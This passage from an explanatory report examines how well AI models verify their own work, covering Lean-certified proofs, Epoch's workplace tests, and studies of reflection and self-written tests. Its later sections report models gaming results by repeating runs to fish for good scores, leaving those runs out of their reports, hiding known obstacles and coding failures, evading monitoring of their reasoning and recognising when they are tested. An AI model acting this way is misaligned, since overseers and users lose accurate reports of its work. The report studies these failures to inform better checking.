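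- A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, listed conditions that would be enough for a proof and admitted that it had not shown that any of them held.
- ProofCouncil, from a team mainly at ETH Zurich, produced a correct proof with a new approach. All three referees called it essentially flawless.

ProofCouncil makes many calls to GPT-5.5 Pro and some to other models. It returned solutions to nine problems, and six of them passed, compared with four for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone on the same nine problems. ProofCouncil cost about 30 times as much. The extra computation seems to have helped, but the test does not separate the effects of better checking and more attempts.

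The referees often found that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail but the hardest one only briefly, sometimes with just a reference to "standard arguments". A checker that gives every step equal attention could therefore approve most of a proof and still miss a gap in the hardest step.

### Proofs certified in Lean

Lean is a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed logical rules. For a theorem stated in that language, it comes very close to the sound verifier described earlier, because a persuasive or confident tone does not affect whether it accepts a proof.

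Models had difficulty writing proofs in a form that Lean could check. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a set of undergraduate competition problems in ordinary language, while the best formal model in their comparison solved less than 19% of the benchmark in Lean. Models that could see Lean's error messages did not always use them well. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a system that runs a separate Lean check at the end, partly because the model writing the proof sometimes stopped while errors remained. The check also rejects any proof that still contains "sorry", which marks a missing step in Lean.

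By late 2026, models were proving major open conjectures, and Lean versions of their proofs followed quickly. OpenAI's October 2026 post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on October 18, a Lean version followed the next day, and OpenAI published both on October 26. In early November, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and Lean certified this proof too. The Quantum Insider reported that month in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot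 get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer.

In both cases a model found the argument, and Lean confirmed that the formal version contains no invalid step. The local smoothing proof existed before its Lean version, and a serious gap would have been hard to repair in a day, so the original argument was probably sound or nearly so. But we cannot tell from a finished proof how many wrong proofs the model accepted along the way, or how often it discarded a right one. Because Lean made the final check, the model, like the planner in LLM-Modulo, did not need to be a reliable verifier.

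Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Someone might formalise it as "for every *N*, there are two different primes *p* and *q* above *N* with *p* − *q* ≤ 2". This omits the requirement that *p* be larger than *q*. The primes *p* = 101 and *q* = 1,009 then satisfy the inequality, because 101 − 1,009 is negative, and the statement follows easily from there being infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of this statement, but the proof would not settle the twin prime conjecture.

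Software can do part of this check. *AXLE* (2026) describes a tool that confirms that a finished file proves the original formal statement, not an altered version. The paper gives two examples of code that compiles without errors but fails the tool's stricter rules. It also describes a deliberate attack that passes the tool but fails a more thorough checker, so the result of even a formal check depends on the program used.

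People who know the subject have to compare the formal statement with the intended one. They need to read the statement and every definition it uses, but not the proof, which may be far longer. For local smoothing, these definitions include those of the waves and of the quantities that measure how concentrated they are. OpenAI published both versions, so mathematicians can compare them.

Human readers also contribute understanding, which a certificate does not. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out that a person may be unable to follow a formal proof that a checker can. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in a November 2026 blog post, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, that human experts had worked through the proof of the conjecture and understood it.

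## Self-checking in real work

Lean can certify a formal proof, but no program can fully grade a research plan, a chart or a short article. Someone who gives such work to a model must either inspect the result, which takes back some of the time saved, or trust the model to catch its own mistakes. Testing whether any checking ability gained from RLVR carries over to such work requires someone to judge each result without an answer key, so most studies are small.

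### Tasks from a research organisation

In October 2026, Epoch AI, which studies trends in artificial intelligence, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the criteria it uses for employees, with 100% meaning that a model could take over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

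The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 put too much information into one graph, while an Epoch designer drew a simple chart. But Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

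When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Without noticing the mistake, Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. So many empty answers should have made it suspect the set-up, and looking at a few of them would probably have revealed the cause.

Epoch published a second round in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks, and Hong graded the work by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so their benchmark performance did not predict how well they would do this work.

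The November findings show that the models relied on their first attempts in research tasks. They also preferred their own output to better human work, much as models favour their own answers in tests with known answers. These habits could reinforce each other, since a model that rates its draft above a better version may be less likely to write another.

Even so, a low score for finished work is weak evidence of poor checking. The model may have missed a fault, detected it but been unable to fix it, or detected it and submitted the work anyway. A test could separate these possibilities by asking the model to list the faults in its own draft, comparing that list with the graders' list, and then showing the model the faults it missed to see whether it can repair them. The model's preference for its own output is better evidence, because there the model is judging work rather than producing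 it. But a model might make that mistake because it cannot recognise good research, whoever wrote it.

### Judging other people's research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise good research by asking them to choose between two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The test does not measure self-checking, because the proposals were other people's, but a model that cannot rank other people's proposals is unlikely to choose well among its own. The human figure also suggests that experts often disagree, so a choice that conflicts with the label is not always a mistake.

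With 92 pairs, the margin of error around 60% is about plus or minus ten points. The best model was therefore probably worse than the human estimate, but it may have been no better than chance. Random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels about 4% of the time. The 60% is also the highest score among several models, which makes luck more likely. If five models guessed independently, at least one would score that high about one time in six.

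Wang (2026) reran the test in November with three newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. The other two scored near chance. Guessing on 92 pairs gives a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so only a score below about 40% would be good evidence that a model consistently disagreed with the experts.

The rerun gives no sign that models get better at judging proposals as they get better at problems with known answers. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But the rerun's sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

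### Repairing a fault that someone else has found

A model can also fail after being told which parts of its work are wrong. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

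A valid new question had to be clear, need only simple mathematics, have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and not copy a published test question. The models had to invent questions in half of the 64 sessions and find existing trick questions that were not already in the test in the other half. Many different questions would have been acceptable, so there was no answer key, but judges could check each question against the rules.

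Each session went as follows:

1. The model proposed four questions.
2. Three language models judged them, and a question failed if any judge found that it broke a rule.
3. The model explained why each failed question had failed and wrote advice to itself in three forms: keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions.
4. It tried to replace the failed questions four times, once with each form of advice and once with none.

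On the first attempt, 59 of 256 questions passed, or 23%. After reflection, the average pass rate was about 44%. The other 197 questions each had four second attempts, and the paper's counts of failures give these results:

| Help with the second attempt | Second attempts that passed | Share of failures that repeated the original fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 89% |
| Own keywords | 26% | 84% |
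| Own instructions | 24% | 85% |
| Own explanation | 35% | 84% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from having another attempt. Keywords and instructions added nothing to a plain retry. Explanations did better overall, but in six of the eight models their advantage was not statistically significant.

Weatherhead and colleagues emphasise that 85% of the failed second attempts broke the same kind of rule as the first attempt. But a few kinds of failure were very common, so about 75% would have matched even if the second failures had been drawn at random from the same mixture. Of all second attempts, including those that passed, about 61% broke the same kind of rule as the first.

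In one session, o4-mini chose a riddle about spreading lily pads, reasoning that it was widely shared but not part of the test. The riddle is one of the test's standard questions. After reflection, the model defended its choice and submitted the riddle again. Both times, it correctly stated the rule against using questions from the test but didn't recognize that the riddle broke it.

Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most corrections happened by chance. The results for inventing questions fit this conclusion, since about 13% of second attempts passed, compared with 17% of first attempts. But when the models had to find existing questions, the pass rate rose from 29% to about 44%, which is harder to explain by chance. Knowing which choices had failed may have helped the models look elsewhere, even if their written advice did not.

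Reasoning models had no advantage in this study. The paper's formal comparison reports a gain of 3.6 points for them and 11.1 for the other models, but those numbers do not match its results for individual models. Those results average about 21.6 points for both the five reasoning models and the three others.

The grading is a weakness of the study. Three of the eight models tested also served as the judges, and their agreement with human graders was only moderate, although two human graders agreed with each other about equally well before discussing their differences. A judge that wrongly objected to a certain kind of question might do so again on the second attempt, and the model would then appear to have repeated a mistake. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. The judges also told the models which questions had failed, so the study is evidence of how well they repair faults but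 not of how many they would have found by themselves.

### Running a test and rereading the work

In software, a model can run its program as well as reread it. Unlike rereading, running the program adds information from outside the model, because the computer carries out the instructions as written, even if the model has misinterpreted them. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can build a website and then operate it to check that its features work. This can reveal a button that does nothing even though the code looks correct.

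When the model writes the test itself, however, it also sets the expected result. Suppose a user wants a program that adds a 10% tip to the food on a restaurant bill but not to the drinks. The model misreads the request and adds 10% to everything. It then writes a test with $40 of food, $20 of drinks and an expected total of $66. The program returns $66 and passes, although the right total is $64. The same test would have caught a typo such as 1.01 for 1.10, because the program would have returned $60.60.

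The mixture of errors therefore matters more than the number of tests. In a made-up example, 80 of 100 programs are right, 10 contain slips and 10 rest on a misreading. The model's tests catch nine of the slips but only two of the misreadings. If all the right programs pass, nine of the 89 programs that pass are wrong. The tests have then accepted nine of the 20 wrong programs, a false acceptance rate of 45%. More tests based on the same reading might catch the last slip, but eight wrong programs would still pass. One sample bill with the correct total, supplied by the user, could catch all eight.

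A mistaken test can also do harm when the program is right, because a model that relies on the test will change correct code until it gives the wrong result. This is a false rejection, and it is hard to notice afterwards because the final program passes every test the model wrote.

Experiments raise the same problem, since a model has to decide whether a bad result comes from the idea or from how it carried out the idea. GPT-6 Astra got this wrong when it blamed the models it was testing for a problem caused by its own token limit. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another possible example from InnovationEval, an Epoch test that asks a model to invent a training technique as useful as one from a recent paper. The technique in that paper was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Fable 5.1, which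 had probably seen the paper during training, began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, although the original researchers had made it work. Fable may have rejected a good idea because of a fault in its own implementation.

### Faults that a model notices but does not report

InnovationEval also produced clear evidence of models that recognised a problem with their results and reported the results anyway. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after Epoch allowed for its slower training and excluded score improvements that did not come from the technique.

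When the two models could not make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so repeating runs and keeping the best one makes a useless technique look good. If the technique has no effect and the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the true average.

The transcripts show that both models understood this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model with higher scores). Its final report mentioned these runs only briefly, and only for some of the measures. Sol's report did not mention them. Both reports also made the techniques sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, the models had identified the problem, so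 better error detection alone would not have made their reports accurate.

OpenAI's own tests show that reporting can get worse from one version to the next. The company found that GPT-6 Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its capabilities and the means available to it, but that test covers what a model says it can do, not what it says it has done or checked. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next models, included a section on "blocker deception". According to the company's summary, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

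The size of this change is less clear. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026), the editor of the software site Pickuma (not the Owen of Epoch), relays a report by The New Stack that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. He notes that the headline leaves out what Astra was compared with. The comparison is probably with GPT-6 Astra, but without the underlying rates, a doubling could mean an increase from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. He advises users to run the code's tests themselves and read the changes before accepting them.

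A user who sees only "all tests pass" cannot tell whether the model ran the tests and they all passed, ran them and left out a failure, or never ran them. An automatic log can settle this because it records each command and its result independently of the model's summary. However, the log cannot show whether the tests were the right ones.

It may become harder to tell a missed error from a concealed one. Epoch could tell them apart in InnovationEval because the models had written down what they were doing. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evasion in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If it reports obstacles more fully when it suspects a test, OpenAI's measurements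 will understate how often it omits them in ordinary work.
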